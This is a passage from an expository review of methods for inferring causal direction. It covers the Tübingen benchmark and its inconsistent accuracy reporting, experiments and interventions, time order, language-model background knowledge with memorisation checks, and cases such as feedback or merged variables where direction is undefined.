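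For real data, Dhir and colleagues use a much more flexible model, built from random smooth curves. When they generated 100 datasets of 1,000 cases each from this model, the estimated error probability was close to zero, so the two directions are easy to tell apart if the model is true. If it is false, the real error probability can differ from the calculated one by up to half the sum of two distances, one for each direction, between the model's predictions and the real distribution of datasets. Nobody knows these distances in practice. They also can't shrink as the datasets get larger, because more data gives more chances to detect the model's errors, so the bound may be too loose to be useful for a large sample.

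Flexible priors don't reveal the causal direction in the linear Gaussian case either. Once both variables have mean 0 and variance 1, using the same prior in each direction gives every dataset the same probability under both models.

### The Tübingen pairs

Since nobody knows how often real mechanisms satisfy these assumptions, researchers test the methods on pairs of variables whose causal direction is known. The standard collection is the Tübingen cause-effect pairs, which Mooij and colleagues assembled. Their 2014 paper describes 100 pairs from 37 datasets, in fields such as meteorology, biology, medicine and economics, and later versions have 108. In one pair, X is the altitude of weather stations and Y is their average temperature. The methods get only the two columns of numbers, without the variable names that would let a person or a language model infer the direction.

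Mooij and colleagues decided the correct causal direction for each pair themselves, using background knowledge, and explain their reasoning. They assume that the correlations are not due to hidden common causes, feedback or biased selection of cases. Their additive noise method got 63 per cent of the pairs right, give or take 10 points, and they concluded that they would need more pairs to get statistically significant results.

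Many pairs come from the same source, so a method that happens to suit one source can get several right answers that amount to only one success. Researchers therefore often report a weighted accuracy, in which related pairs count for less.

Stienstra (2026), in *One Ruler*, reran several methods under one set of rules. Each method had to choose a direction for every pair, and the rules ruled out adjusting a method to improve its score on the benchmark. These are the weighted results:

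| Method | How it chooses a direction | Weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SLOPE | Shortest description of a fitted curve and its errors | 77.2% |
| Stienstra's compressor | Smallest compressed file after sorting one column by the other | 74.7% |
| RECI | Smallest prediction error | 70.7% |
| IGCI | Traces of the mechanism in the effect's distribution | 66.1% |

The differences are too small to rank the methods with much confidence. The compressor's 95 per cent interval runs from 63 to 85 per cent, which includes all four results. SLOPE's figure comes from 100 pairs and the others from 102, but on those 100 pairs the compressor scores 76.0 per cent. The compressor has no adjustable parameters and uses a standard file-compression program, so more elaborate methods don't seem to gain much here.

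*FoundCause* gives a less favourable picture of the older methods. In this paper, Blöbaum, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) train a neural network on artificial datasets with known causal graphs, then apply it to real data without further training. It got 78 of 102 Tübingen pairs right, the most of any method they tested, but weighting changes the order:

| Method | Unweighted accuracy | Weighted accuracy |
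|---|---|---|
| FoundCause | 76.5% | 68.4% |
| CDFM, another pretrained network | 67.6% | 57.4% |
| SLOPPY, a successor to SLOPE | 60.3% | 69.8% |
| HECI, a method for two variables | 60.3% | 68.9% |
| RECI | 58.8% | 63.7% |
| DirectLiNGAM, based on the linear non-Gaussian theorem | 49.0% | 49.8% |

FoundCause's lead in the first column comes partly from pairs that share a source. The weighted column better indicates performance on a new kind of data, and in that column FoundCause is level with two much simpler methods.

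*Graph Dirichlet Energy for Fitting-Free Bivariate Causal Inference* (Daniušis, 2026) reports a third comparison, using 99 pairs. The highest weighted figure is 81.6 per cent, for GRCI, a method that allows the amount of noise to vary with the cause. GRCI's interval runs from 70 to 90 per cent and overlaps with those of most of the other methods.

### Why the headline figures don't compare

RECI has different results across the three comparisons. It predicts each variable from the other and treats the direction with the smaller error as causal, but the user has to choose what kind of curve to fit.

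| Comparison | Curve | Pairs | Weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stienstra | a square term and a constant | 102 | 70.7% |
| Blöbaum and colleagues | a cubic polynomial | 102 | 63.7% |
| Daniušis, first version | a cube term and a constant | 99 | 73.6% |
| Daniušis, second version | a general polynomial | 99 | 65.6% |

These choices change the same method's result by about ten points, more than the gap between most of its competitors. Stienstra's own rerun partly shares the problem, because it uses the type of curve that worked best on real data in the RECI paper. Stienstra reports that fixing the type in advance lowers the result to between 63 and 65 per cent.

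Leaving out difficult pairs also raises accuracy. SLOPE's published figure is 82.4 per cent. Stienstra got 81.7 per cent from the stored results by counting only the pairs for which SLOPE gave a result, and 77.2 per cent by counting all the pairs. Only two pairs had no result, but they evidently count heavily in the score. Similarly, the compressor is right on 89 per cent of pairs when only the quarter with the most decisive scores is counted. Such a figure is useful to someone who can leave the other pairs undecided, but it isn't comparable with an accuracy for the whole benchmark.

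Some papers report other measures instead of accuracy. Dhir and colleagues' figure of 78.3 for the Tübingen pairs is the area under a curve (AUC), which measures how reliably a method gives higher scores to pairs where X is the cause than to pairs where Y is. A method can rank pairs well and still put the cutoff between the two directions in the wrong place, which lowers its accuracy.

*Causal Direction from Convergence Time* (Tamim, 2026) reports by far the highest figure, 96 per cent on 108 pairs. Tamim trains one neural network to predict Y from X and another to predict X from Y, and takes the direction that trains faster as causal. Always choosing the more common direction would score 72.2 per cent, or 78 of the 108 pairs. A method that tends to pick the first column as the cause, for any reason, would therefore do well unless the experimenter shuffles the columns. Dhir and colleagues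 balance the directions to prevent this, and Blöbaum and colleagues average over random column orders. Tamim doesn't mention either precaution, or any weighting of the pairs, when describing the experiment.

Ties could strongly affect this test. Training stops when a network's error falls below 5 per cent of the variance or after 10,000 steps. With a noisy pair, both networks may run to the step limit, which makes the difference zero. Most of the reported differences are close to zero. The theory has problems too. Tamim writes that the direction isn't identifiable when two values of X can give the same average Y, but Peters and colleagues show that it is. Tamim also lists Y = X² plus noise as correct in all 30 runs in one table and as wrong in all ten in another. The 96 per cent is therefore weak evidence that training speed reveals causal direction until someone repeats the test with shuffled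 columns and a stated rule for ties.

### When the units give the answer away

Tamim also shows that the method's answer can depend on the scale of the variables. For Y = X³ plus noise, with X having variance 1, the variance of Y is about 15. Using the raw numbers, the method found the right direction in 6 of 30 runs. With both variables rescaled to variance 1, it was right in 26. Rescaling didn't change the causal relationship, but the error target in raw units had been much harder to reach for Y because of its larger variance.

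In simulated graphs, differences in scale can make a method look better than it is. If the first variable in a chain has variance 1 and each later variable equals the one before it plus independent noise of variance 1, the variances are 1, 2, 3 and so on. Sorting the variables by variance then gives the causal order. Blöbaum and colleagues call this pattern var-sortability, a term they take from Reisach and colleagues, who warned in 2021 that it can make simulated benchmarks easy to game. In real data, the order of the variances may depend only on the units, such as whether someone recorded a length in metres or centimetres.

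A theorem about Gaussian models has a similar weakness. If every noise term in a linear Gaussian model has the same variance, the joint distribution determines the graph, which breaks the tie described earlier. But changing a variable's units changes its noise variance, so Peters and colleagues caution that the theorem isn't sensible for many applications.

Rescaling every variable to variance 1 removes this clue but leaves others. Daniušis tested a rule that looks at each column separately and ignores which values occur together, so it can't detect any relationship between the columns. After rescaling, the rule was still right on at least 92 per cent of the pairs in five simulated collections. On the Tübingen pairs it was right on only 26.3 per cent, so reversing its answers would have scored 73.7 per cent. High accuracy on simulated pairs may therefore reflect how the simulation generates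 its columns.

Replacing each value with its rank goes further, since ranks stay the same under any transformation that preserves order, such as taking logarithms. This raised the unweighted accuracy of Daniušis's own method on the Tübingen pairs from 58.6 to 68.4 per cent, but lowered that of Stienstra's compressor by 16 percentage points. No rescaling is neutral for every method. The additive noise assumption also depends on the scale, because noise added to Y becomes a multiplying factor when Y is replaced by its exponential.

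The Tübingen benchmark assumes that one variable in each pair causes the other, so even a method that did well on every pair would have solved an easier problem than most researchers face. Mooij and colleagues mention that countries with more storks also have more human births, probably because larger countries have more of both. Stienstra simulated 500 pairs in which the variables were related only through a hidden common cause. The compressor still chose a direction for them, at chance level, though its scores were usually much smaller than for real causal pairs. SLOPE's scores did not show this difference.

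## How do experiments, time order and background knowledge settle direction?

Methods that infer causal direction from the shape of the data depend on hard-to-check assumptions about mechanisms. An experiment needs fewer such assumptions because the experimenter knows which variable the change started in.

### What one experiment settles

Suppose a laboratory has measured the activity of four genes, and the independences in the data give the undirected chain A – B – C – D. The chain has no colliders, so the class has four members, one for each gene where the arrows could start. The laboratory now randomises B by setting its activity with a coin flip. Any gene that then varies with B must be downstream of it.

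| Graph | Does A vary with B? | Does C vary with B? |
|---|---|---|
| A → B → C → D | no | yes |
| A ← B → C → D | yes | yes |
| A ← B ← C → D | yes | no |
| A ← B ← C ← D | yes | no |

The experiment shows the direction of both links at B. If it shows that B → C, then C → D must hold too, because D → C would make C a collider, which the observational data have already ruled out. If it shows that C → B, the link between C and D can still point either way, and a second experiment on C or D is needed to settle it. Randomising A would have been a worse choice, because it identifies the whole graph only if A is the source and otherwise leaves three candidates.

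*N−1 Experiments Suffice to Determine the Causal Relations Among N Variables* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2004) proves that randomising a variable X determines the direction of every link between X and another variable. Suppose X and Y are linked. If Y varies with the randomised X, then X influences Y, perhaps through other variables. An arrow Y → X would then close a loop, so the link must be X → Y. If Y doesn't vary with X, the link must be Y → X.

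This argument requires knowing that X and Y are linked, which the experiment on X can't always show. Randomising X removes any influence of Y on X, so Y → X and no link look the same. Observational data or an experiment on Y can distinguish them.

### Equivalence under a set of interventions

*Characterization and Greedy Learning of Interventional Markov Equivalence Classes* (Hauser and Bühlmann, 2011) extends Markov equivalence to experiments. Two graphs are equivalent under a set of experiments if they allow the same combinations of distributions, with one distribution for each experiment. Observation alone counts as an experiment in which no variables are set.

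If at least one experiment leaves each variable alone, two graphs are equivalent exactly when they meet two conditions:

- They have the same adjacencies and the same v-structures.
- For each experiment, they still have the same adjacencies after we delete every arrow into a variable that the experiment sets.

In the gene example, the experiment on B deletes the arrow C → B from both of the last two graphs and leaves their other links in place, so they remain equivalent. The experiment deletes A → B from the first graph and nothing from the second. Squires and Uhler explain that the same test follows from adding a node for each intervention (much like Dawid's decision nodes) and then comparing v-structures as usual.

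An experiment that sets both variables in a link deletes the arrow between them whichever way it points, so it can't reveal the direction. Randomising all four genes at once would therefore not reveal the direction of any link.

### How many experiments are enough?

A traditional way to test for a direct effect is to hold everything else constant. Eberhardt and colleagues calculate how many experiments this would take for ten genes with three levels of activity each. There are 45 pairs of genes, and for each pair the other eight genes have 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations of levels, so the worst case needs 295,245 experiments. They prove that nine are enough if researchers randomise one gene at a time and analyse how all the others vary.

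In general, N − 1 experiments are enough to settle causal direction among N variables when N is greater than two. The last variable needs no experiment because experiments on the other variables have already tested its links to them. In the worst case, all N − 1 are necessary, even if the experimenter uses the earlier results to choose each new experiment.

Randomising several variables at once, independently of one another, is much faster. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, first presented in 2005, prove that about log₂(N) + 1 experiments are enough for N variables. For example, eight variables can have the three-digit binary codes 000 to 111. The first experiment randomises every variable whose first digit is 1, and the second and third do the same for the second and third digits. Any two codes differ in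 at least one digit, so for every pair, some experiment randomises one variable and leaves the other free. All three experiments randomise variable 111, so they can't show whether anything influences it. A fourth round, with no randomisation, fills that gap. Seven variables don't need the code 111, so three experiments are enough.

| Variables | Experiments, one variable at a time | Experiments, any number at once |
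|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6 | 3 |
| 8 | 7 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 999 | 10 |

These are worst cases, in which every pair of variables is linked, so observation alone directs nothing. Researchers who start from a sparser graph can need fewer experiments. *Two Optimal Strategies for Active Learning of Causal Models from Interventional Data* (2012) proves Eberhardt's conjecture about how to choose them. At each step, researchers should find the largest group of variables in which every pair is joined by an undirected link, then choose the experiment that shrinks that group most. In the gene chain, the largest such group is a pair. Randomising B and D together directs all three links in one experiment, because each link has exactly one randomised end.

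The counts assume faithfulness, no feedback, no hidden common causes and no biased selection of cases. They also assume that researchers can randomise any variable and have enough data to get every independence test right.

Hidden common causes are the biggest obstacle. Eberhardt and colleagues conjectured in 2005 that N single-variable experiments would still be enough when such causes exist. *Experimental Indistinguishability of Causal Structures* (Eberhardt 2013) gives what amounts to a counterexample. X influences Y and Y influences Z, while one hidden variable influences both X and Z and another influences both Y and Z. Single-variable experiments can't settle whether there is also a direct arrow from X to Z. If we randomise X, it affects Z through Y anyway, and conditioning on Y to block that route opens a path through the hidden cause of Y and Z. If we randomise Y, the hidden cause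 of X and Z keeps them dependent.

Randomising X and Y together usually shows whether there is a direct arrow from X to Z. Single-variable experiments can also show this if every effect is linear, because we can check whether the effect of X on Y multiplied by the effect of Y on Z equals the whole effect of X on Z. But Eberhardt also constructs two models, one with the direct arrow and one without, that give the same results in every possible experiment on the three recorded variables. In this example, only the existence of the direct arrow is in doubt, not the directions of the other arrows.

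### When the intervention is imprecise

A drug meant to suppress gene B may also suppress gene C directly. If the true arrow is C → B, C will still vary with the dose, and the laboratory will wrongly conclude that B → C. Researchers call this a "fat-hand" intervention. Eberhardt and Scheines warn in *Interventions and Causal Inference* that the counts of experiments needed don't hold in general when interventions on different variables are correlated in this way.

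Sometimes nobody knows which variables an intervention changed. Gamella, Taeb and colleagues (2022), in *Characterization and Greedy Learning of Gaussian Structural Causal Models under Unknown Interventions*, work out what one can still learn in linear Gaussian models. In the earlier example, X → Y and Y → X fit equally well when X has variance 1 and Y = 0.5X + N, with noise N of variance 0.75. Suppose that under new conditions the mean of X is 2 higher, and so the mean of Y is 1 higher. Someone who knows that only X was targeted can infer X → Y. Without that knowledge, Y → X still fits equally well. In that model X = 0.5Y + M, where M is noise, and the new conditions could have raised the mean of Y by 1 and the mean of M by 1.5, which would raise the mean of X by 0.5 × 1 + 1.5 = 2.

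A change in variance is more informative. If the variance of X rises from 1 to 4, the slope for predicting Y from X stays at 0.5, but the slope for predicting X from Y rises from 0.5 to about 1.14. Under Y → X, the mechanism that produces X from Y would have had to change, which the model of Gamella and colleagues doesn't allow. They also have to assume that the noise variances that change do so by different factors. If the variances of X and N both quadrupled, both slopes would stay at 0.5 and the two directions would again fit equally well.

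Other interventions change a variable without fully determining it. Assigning people's incomes at random would be unethical and very expensive, but one could add $10,000 a year to the incomes of a random group. Their incomes would still depend on their education and family background. This is called a soft intervention, and it gives the same kind of evidence as the street cleaner's random visits. The extra money should correlate with health if income affects health, but not if health affects income.

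Soft interventions, or nudges, remove no arrows, so researchers can make many at once without hiding any causal links. Eberhardt and Scheines show that a single experiment with independent nudges to N − 1 of the variables can determine the direction of every link if there are no hidden common causes. This takes more data than randomisation because the independence tests condition on more variables. Nudges also leave the influence of hidden common causes intact. With two variables, nudging both can still reveal the direction, but Eberhardt and Scheines give two graphs over three variables, with a hidden common cause for each pair, that no set of nudges can distinguish. A nudge may also change an aspect of a variable that its neighbour doesn't respond to, just as the dog bite changed only which hand the terrorist used.

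### Environments that change on their own

Conditions often differ between hospitals, countries or years without any experiment. If the difference affects only how a cause arises, the distribution of the effect given the cause stays the same. Moving weather stations uphill, for example, changes their altitudes but not the distribution of temperature at a given altitude. The 2018 paper *Characterizing and Learning Equivalence Classes of Causal DAGs under Interventions* uses such stable conditional distributions to extend the equivalence test to soft interventions.

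Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen turned the idea into a method called invariant prediction in 2016. To find the direct causes of Y, the method tests every set of other variables and keeps the sets that predict Y in the same way in every environment. A variable counts as a cause only if it belongs to all the sets that pass. In the example with the changed variance, the set containing only X passes because the slope stays at 0.5 and the noise around the line is unchanged. The empty set fails because the variance of Y rises from 1 to 1.75, so the method identifies X as a cause of Y.

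The method doesn't require knowing what changed between environments, but the mechanism that produces Y must have stayed the same. Gamella and colleagues point out that such methods often recover only part of the graph and tend to be overly cautious. For instance, if the environments hardly differ, the empty set of causes also passes the test, and the method identifies no causes.

Another approach builds on a theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti about data whose order carries no information. The theorem lets us treat an unlimited sequence of such data as independent draws from a distribution with unknown parameters. In 2023, Siyuan Guo and colleagues proved causal versions of it, in which the cause and the mechanism have separate parameters that vary independently across environments.

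Suppose we pick two weather stations in each of many countries, and that how mountainous a country is gives no information about its climate at sea level. Once we know the first station's altitude, the second station's altitude gives no further information about the first one's temperature. But once we know the first station's temperature, the second one's temperature still gives information about the first one's altitude, because it helps us judge whether the first station is cold because it's high up or because the whole country is cold. This difference helps us infer the causal direction, but we would miss it if we pooled all the stations into one table. The inference fails if mountainous countries also tend to have colder climates at sea level, because the independence we assumed no longer holds.

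### What time order can exclude

If causes come before their effects, no arrow can run from a later variable to an earlier one. A complete and correct time order settles every direction when there are no hidden common causes, because the independences show which variables are linked and each arrow must run from the earlier variable to the later one.

Knowing part of the time order can help a lot or very little. In the gene chain, learning that A changes first shows that A is the source, which settles the direction of every link. Learning that D changes last rules out only the graph in which D is the source, leaving the other three.

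Time order can't rule out a hidden common cause. For example, a drop in air pressure causes both a barometer's fall and the storm that follows. Because the barometer falls first, the storm didn't cause the fall. But someone who recorded only the barometer and the storm would find a strong correlation and could wrongly draw an arrow from the barometer to the storm.

The recorded order may also be wrong. A patient may develop a fever on Monday and test positive for an infection on Wednesday, although the infection began the week before. Eberhardt and Scheines mention such delayed measurements as a reason time order doesn't always separate causes from effects. Prices and wages averaged over the same year have no time order at all, and each may have influenced the other during that year.

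### Background knowledge and language models

Researchers usually know some directions before they collect any data. For example, a treatment can't change a patient's age. Even the classic theory of experiments relies on such knowledge. Eberhardt and Scheines explain that the designs the statistician Ronald Fisher described in 1935 require the experimenter to decide in advance which variables are possible causes and which are possible effects.

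Language models offer an easy way to collect background knowledge. In 2023, Emre Kıcıman and colleagues gave GPT-4 the names of the variables in each Tübingen pair and asked which one causes the other. It was right about 97 per cent of the time, far more often than most methods that use the measurements. But GPT-4 had only names such as "altitude" and "temperature", so its answers came from what people had written about those variables, not from the data. If someone relabelled Davis's rain and sprinkler table as a table about camping, a model that went by the names would draw a different graph for the same sixteen numbers.

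Judging whole graphs is harder than judging pairs that are known to be causally related. Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026), in *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, tested 12 open-weight models on six published graphs. For each ordered pair of variables, they asked whether the first directly causes the second. These are the models' error rates when the right answer was no:

| Relation in the published graph | Wrongly answered yes |
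|---|---|
| The second variable directly causes the first | 36.0% |
| The first causes the second only through other variables | 40.0% |
| Neither of these | 28.2% |

The models were also overconfident, stating a confidence of at least 80 out of 100 for 84.6 per cent of their wrong answers about reversed arrows. Kumar and colleagues then made four of the models choose between the two directions and no direct link. On the largest graph, two of the four found none of the arrows that ran from the second-named variable to the first, so the order in which the question listed the variables probably affected their answers. That graph has 186 variables, all with code-like names from which a model can infer little. The models tested have at most 72 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better.

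Language models can also score well by recalling benchmark graphs from memory, because many of these graphs have been public for decades. The usual check is to ask a model to reproduce a graph without showing it the variables. Kumar and colleagues found signs of familiarity in 5 of 72 combinations of model and graph, all involving a version of Asia, a small textbook network about lung disease. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) reports that gpt-5-nano reproduced Asia almost perfectly but got only 2 of 15 arrows right for another network.

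Another way to check for memorisation is to disguise the variables. *DMCD* (2026) replaced variable names with neutral labels and reworded the descriptions, and concluded that its model was interpreting the descriptions rather than recalling the graph. *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery* (2026) found that adding a language model helped no more on networks that were easier to recognise. However, a language model had also supplied the recognisability scores, and the paper leaves open whether memory contributed. Ruling out memorisation would make benchmark scores a better guide to performance on new problems, but the model's answers would still come from recorded human knowledge.

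Combining that knowledge with data can help. In *Schema-Guided LLM Verification and Conflict Resolution*, Batool, Qiu and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-4o's graph with one from a search that scores graphs on the data, and used both sources to resolve disagreements. They first checked whether GPT-4o had memorised the datasets. It named all 11 variables in Sachs, a well-known protein dataset, but no more than four in any of the other five, so they left Sachs out of their main results. The table gives F1 scores, which are 1 if a method finds all the right arrows and no others.

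| Dataset | GPT-4o with variable descriptions | Data alone | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebral palsy | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Gait | 0.26 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Coma | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.98 |
| Milk filtration | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.88 |

Without the descriptions, GPT-4o's score for milk filtration falls from 0.72 to 0.07. Combining GPT-4o's judgements with the data gives the best result on four of the five datasets, but on gait, where GPT-4o's own graph is poor, the combination does worse than the data alone.

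## Are there cases with no single causal direction to find?

In the gene chain, one of the four candidate graphs was right, and a good enough experiment would show which. In other systems, someone can know exactly how everything works and still be unable to say whether X causes Y or Y causes X, because the answer depends on what people do to the system or how coarsely they describe it. More data won't help until the question specifies which action or level of detail is meant.

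### Variables linked by definition

Doctors once thought that high cholesterol caused heart attacks. Later research distinguished LDL cholesterol, which promotes heart disease, from HDL cholesterol, which protects against it. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, work through an invented example in which each kind is either high or low.

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Share of people | Probability of heart disease |
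|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 48% | 0.4 |
| high | low | medium | 12% | 0.1 |
| low | high | medium | 32% | 0.8 |
| high | high | high | 8% | 0.3 |

Among people with medium total cholesterol, the probability of heart disease is about 0.61, compared with 0.48 in the whole population. Setting everyone's total to medium would have no single effect on heart disease, because the effect depends on how it is done. A drug that makes HDL high and LDL low would lower the probability to 0.1, while one that makes HDL low and LDL high would raise it to 0.8, though both set the total to medium. A randomised trial of either drug would give a clear result, with no sign that it depended on the choice of drug.

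A sum can still be a legitimate cause. In a second version of the example, heart disease depends only on total cholesterol, so every way of reaching a medium total gives the same 0.3 probability of heart disease. The effect of total cholesterol on another disease that responds only to HDL would still be ambiguous.

The way variables are defined can also make it impossible to change one without changing another. *Phenomenological Causality* (Janzing and Garrido Mejia, 2022) gives the example of the hours a person spends each day on work, exercise, sleep and everything else. The four numbers must add up to 24, so they are dependent, and nobody can add an hour of exercise without taking an hour from something else. The effect of more exercise on health therefore can't be separated from the effect of doing less of whatever activity it replaces.

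Spirtes shows in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference* that merely redescribing a system can create such dependences. Take two particles whose positions are independent and have variance 1. Let C be twice the first position plus the second, and D the first plus twice the second. C and D have a correlation of 0.8, but neither influences the other, and they have no hidden common cause, because they are just the two positions expressed in different terms. The same redescription can turn an arrow into a loop. If B = 3A plus noise, the graph is A → B, but once the system has settled, the equation for 2A + B contains A + 2B, and the equation for A + 2B contains 2A + B.

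Spirtes accepts that the original variables are real and the sums are artificial in the case of the particles, since the particles are in different places and nobody could reliably change C while leaving D alone. But GDP and inflation don't occupy separate places, and neither do two personality traits. And a drug might well change total cholesterol without changing the difference between the two kinds.

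### Systems that have settled

The ideal gas law, PV = kT, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, but it has no causal direction. In 1953 the economist Herbert Simon proposed a way to get one. We start with the variables that outside conditions fix, then solve for the others in turn. A variable causes the ones we can solve for only after we know its value.

Weinberger's *Intervening and Letting Go* applies this to the same gas, governed by the same law, in two different containers. If the container is sealed and sits in a heat bath, outside conditions fix the gas's temperature and volume, and the pressure follows, so volume is a cause of pressure. If the container has a movable piston with a weight on top, the weight fixes the pressure and the volume adjusts, so pressure is a cause of volume.

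Simon's method therefore requires us to specify which variables are external. *Conditional independences and causal relations implied by sets of equations* (Blom, van Diepen and Mooij, 2020) illustrates this with a thermometer whose reading equals the room temperature. The equation alone doesn't determine which one causes the other. Normally the temperature is external and causes the reading. But if the thermometer is broken and someone adjusts the heating to match its reading, the reading causes the temperature.

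Feedback can reverse the arrows as a system settles. When a bathtub is filling with the tap running and the drain open, greater depth raises the pressure at the drain, and greater pressure speeds up the outflow. The order is depth → pressure → outflow, and the outflow in turn lowers the depth. Once outflow equals inflow, the level stops changing and Simon's method gives the opposite order. The inflow determines the outflow, the outflow and the drain's size determine the pressure, and the pressure determines the depth.

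Suppose 10 litres a minute flow into a bathtub and someone doubles the size of the drain. The outflow jumps, so the water level falls until the outflow is back to 10 litres a minute, at half the original pressure and depth. Across many bathtubs whose levels have settled, drain size and outflow are therefore independent, although both are related to pressure. A search procedure would draw drain → pressure ← outflow, then pressure → depth.

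This graph gives correct predictions for some changes. If someone moved the bathtub to the Moon, the weaker gravity would change only the depth, once the water had settled again. But the graph gives a wrong prediction if someone holds the depth constant by adding or removing water. Depth has no outgoing arrows, so the graph implies that fixing it would affect nothing else, but it would actually determine the pressure and the outflow.

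The general problem, described by Dash (2003) in *Caveats for Causal Reasoning with Equilibrium Models*, is that holding a variable fixed and then letting the rest of the system settle can give a different answer from letting everything settle and then applying the do operation to the resulting graph. Dash also simulated the bathtub and found that a search procedure recovered four different graphs as the time between measurements changed, each correct for its own timescale. Voortman, Dash and Druzdzel (2010), in *Learning Causal Models That Make Correct Manipulation Predictions With Time Series Data*, conclude that most existing discovery algorithms are unreliable for predicting the effects of interventions.

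Weinberger disagrees with Dash about what this means. Locking the piston and releasing it are both physical actions, and each creates a system with its own causal graph. The graph for the free piston wrongly predicts the effect of locking it, and the graph for the locked piston can't predict the effect of releasing it. Weinberger sees no reason to count only the first failure as a defect. This seems right about the gas, but it doesn't help a researcher who only has data from after the system has settled and doesn't know that it contains feedback.

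Biologists may often be in that position. Blom and Mooij (2021), in *Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems*, study systems in which a variable responds to a lasting change and then returns to its old value, as the outflow does. In a simple model of a viral infection, if the body produces the cells that the virus attacks faster, the number of infected cells rises only until the immune response catches up. Discovery algorithms applied to protein signalling data have repeatedly returned arrows opposite to those biologists expect. Blom and Mooij suggest that unrecognised feedback could be the reason, though measurement error could also explain it.

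### Loops that never show in a snapshot

Sometimes two variables each drive the other. Suppose this year's wage growth is half of last year's wage growth, plus a quarter of last year's price growth, plus noise. Suppose also that price growth follows the same rule with wages and prices swapped, and that the noise terms are independent and Gaussian. Wages and prices then influence each other equally strongly, so there is no single causal direction between them.

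Drawing a separate point for each year removes the loop, because every arrow runs from one year to the next. But someone with data from a single year sees only two columns with a correlation of 4/11, or about 0.36. One-way influence in either direction or a hidden common cause could produce the same correlation.

Non-Gaussian noise provides more evidence about the causal graph, but doesn't always determine it. *Distributional Equivalence in Linear Non-Gaussian Latent-Variable Cyclic Causal Models* (Dai, Albrecht and colleagues, 2026) shows exactly when two linear graphs with any pattern of loops and hidden variables can produce the same distributions. The paper's algorithm returns the whole class of equivalent graphs, so some directions may remain undetermined.

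### What a coarse description can do to an arrow

Measuring a system too rarely can reverse its arrows. Hyttinen, Plis and colleagues (2016), in *Causal Discovery from Subsampled Time Series Data by Constraint Optimization*, give a simple rule for systems in which every influence takes one time step. In data recorded every u steps, an arrow from X to Y means that the true graph has a path from X to Y exactly u arrows long. Applying this rule to a loop of three variables gives a surprising result:

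| Measured at | Arrows between the variables |
|---|---|
| every step | A → B → C → A |
| every second step | A → C → B → A |
| every third step | none |
| every fourth step | A → B → C → A |

Measuring the variables only at every second step reverses all three arrows. The graph is still accurate for two-step effects, since changing A changes C two steps later but not B. But a researcher who used it to infer immediate effects would get every direction wrong.

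Adding up or averaging time steps can also make a one-way influence look like a two-way loop, because delayed effects end up in the same period as their causes. *The Granularity Paradox* (2026) cites this as a 1976 result by Tiao and Wei.

Merged variables may have no single causal direction between them. Janzing and Garrido Mejia describe a system with two separate parts. In the first, X₁ determines Y₁, and in the second, Y₂ determines X₂. For example, a shop's advertising might determine its sales in one town, while a shop in another town spends a fixed share of its sales on advertising. Someone who can act only in the first town will find that average advertising across the two shops affects average sales, but not the reverse. Someone who can act only in the second will find the opposite. Both are right about the averages, so the direction depends on which actions are available.

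Merging variables is safe under some conditions. *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) requires the merged variables to "work the same way" under every intervention the model allows, and the two shops don't meet this requirement. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) proves that averages can form a valid causal model in certain cases. *On the Recoverability of Causal Relations from Bulk Gene Expression Data* (2026) shows that gene activity averaged over many cells keeps the conditional independences of the single cells if the relationships are linear, but generally not otherwise. For instance, if gene B's activity is the square of gene A's, B's average depends partly on how much A's activity varies between cells, which can't be worked out from A's average.

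### What makes something a cause at all?

If direction can depend on timescale and on the available actions, one may wonder what it consists of even in a simple case like rain and a wet pavement. Bertrand Russell argued in 1913 that advanced physics has no use for causes. Nothing in the equations of gravitational astronomy corresponds to an arrow. They relate the state of the planets at one time to their state at another, and one can calculate the past from the future as easily as the future from the past.

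The philosopher Nancy Cartwright gave the best-known reply to Russell in 1979. She argued that people need causes to tell effective strategies from ineffective ones. Customers of a certain insurer may live longer than average, but buying a policy to live longer would be a bad plan, and the correlation alone doesn't explain why. Russell could accept this and still be right about fundamental physics, so the reply mainly shows that causes are indispensable somewhere.

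James Woodward's interventionism, set out most fully in 2003, builds on this link with action. Roughly, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. The intervention must take over control of X from its usual causes, affect Y only through X, and be independent of Y's other causes. These conditions use the idea of a cause, so the definition is circular. Woodward accepts that it doesn't reduce causation to anything simpler, but argues that it is still informative because we can check whether something is an intervention on X without already knowing whether X causes Y.

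Janzing and Garrido Mejia think the circularity causes trouble when nobody can inspect the mechanism. They imagine a closed box with several dials and knobs. To know whether a knob acts directly on only one dial, one has to know which dials influence the others, which is what turning the knobs was supposed to reveal. Their solution is to start with a list of elementary actions. They say X causes Y if every action on the list changes exactly one of P(X) and P(Y | X).

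They illustrate a version of this with an urn of red and blue balls. A player may swap a red ball for a blue one or the reverse, and may add or remove a red ball. Swaps change the number of blue balls but keep the total fixed, so the number of red balls follows from the number of blue. Adding or removing a red ball changes the relation between the two numbers without changing the number of blue balls. By the definition, the number of blue balls therefore causes the number of red balls. If the rules let the player add and remove blue balls instead, the direction is reversed. The definition avoids circularity, but it makes causal direction depend on the list of allowed actions, and in an urn it's hard to see what else could decide it.

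Davis ends *Bayesian Networks Aren't Necessarily Causal* by objecting that interventions seem "almost anthropomorphic". Davis thinks cause and effect should make sense within a system, since nothing exists outside the universe to intervene on it. For most purposes this objection is easy to answer, because an intervention only has to come from outside the model. A person who covers the pavement with a tarpaulin, for example, is outside a model of rain and pavements. This answer fails for a model of the whole universe, and Pearl accepts that causality disappears from such a model because nobody is left to manipulate it.

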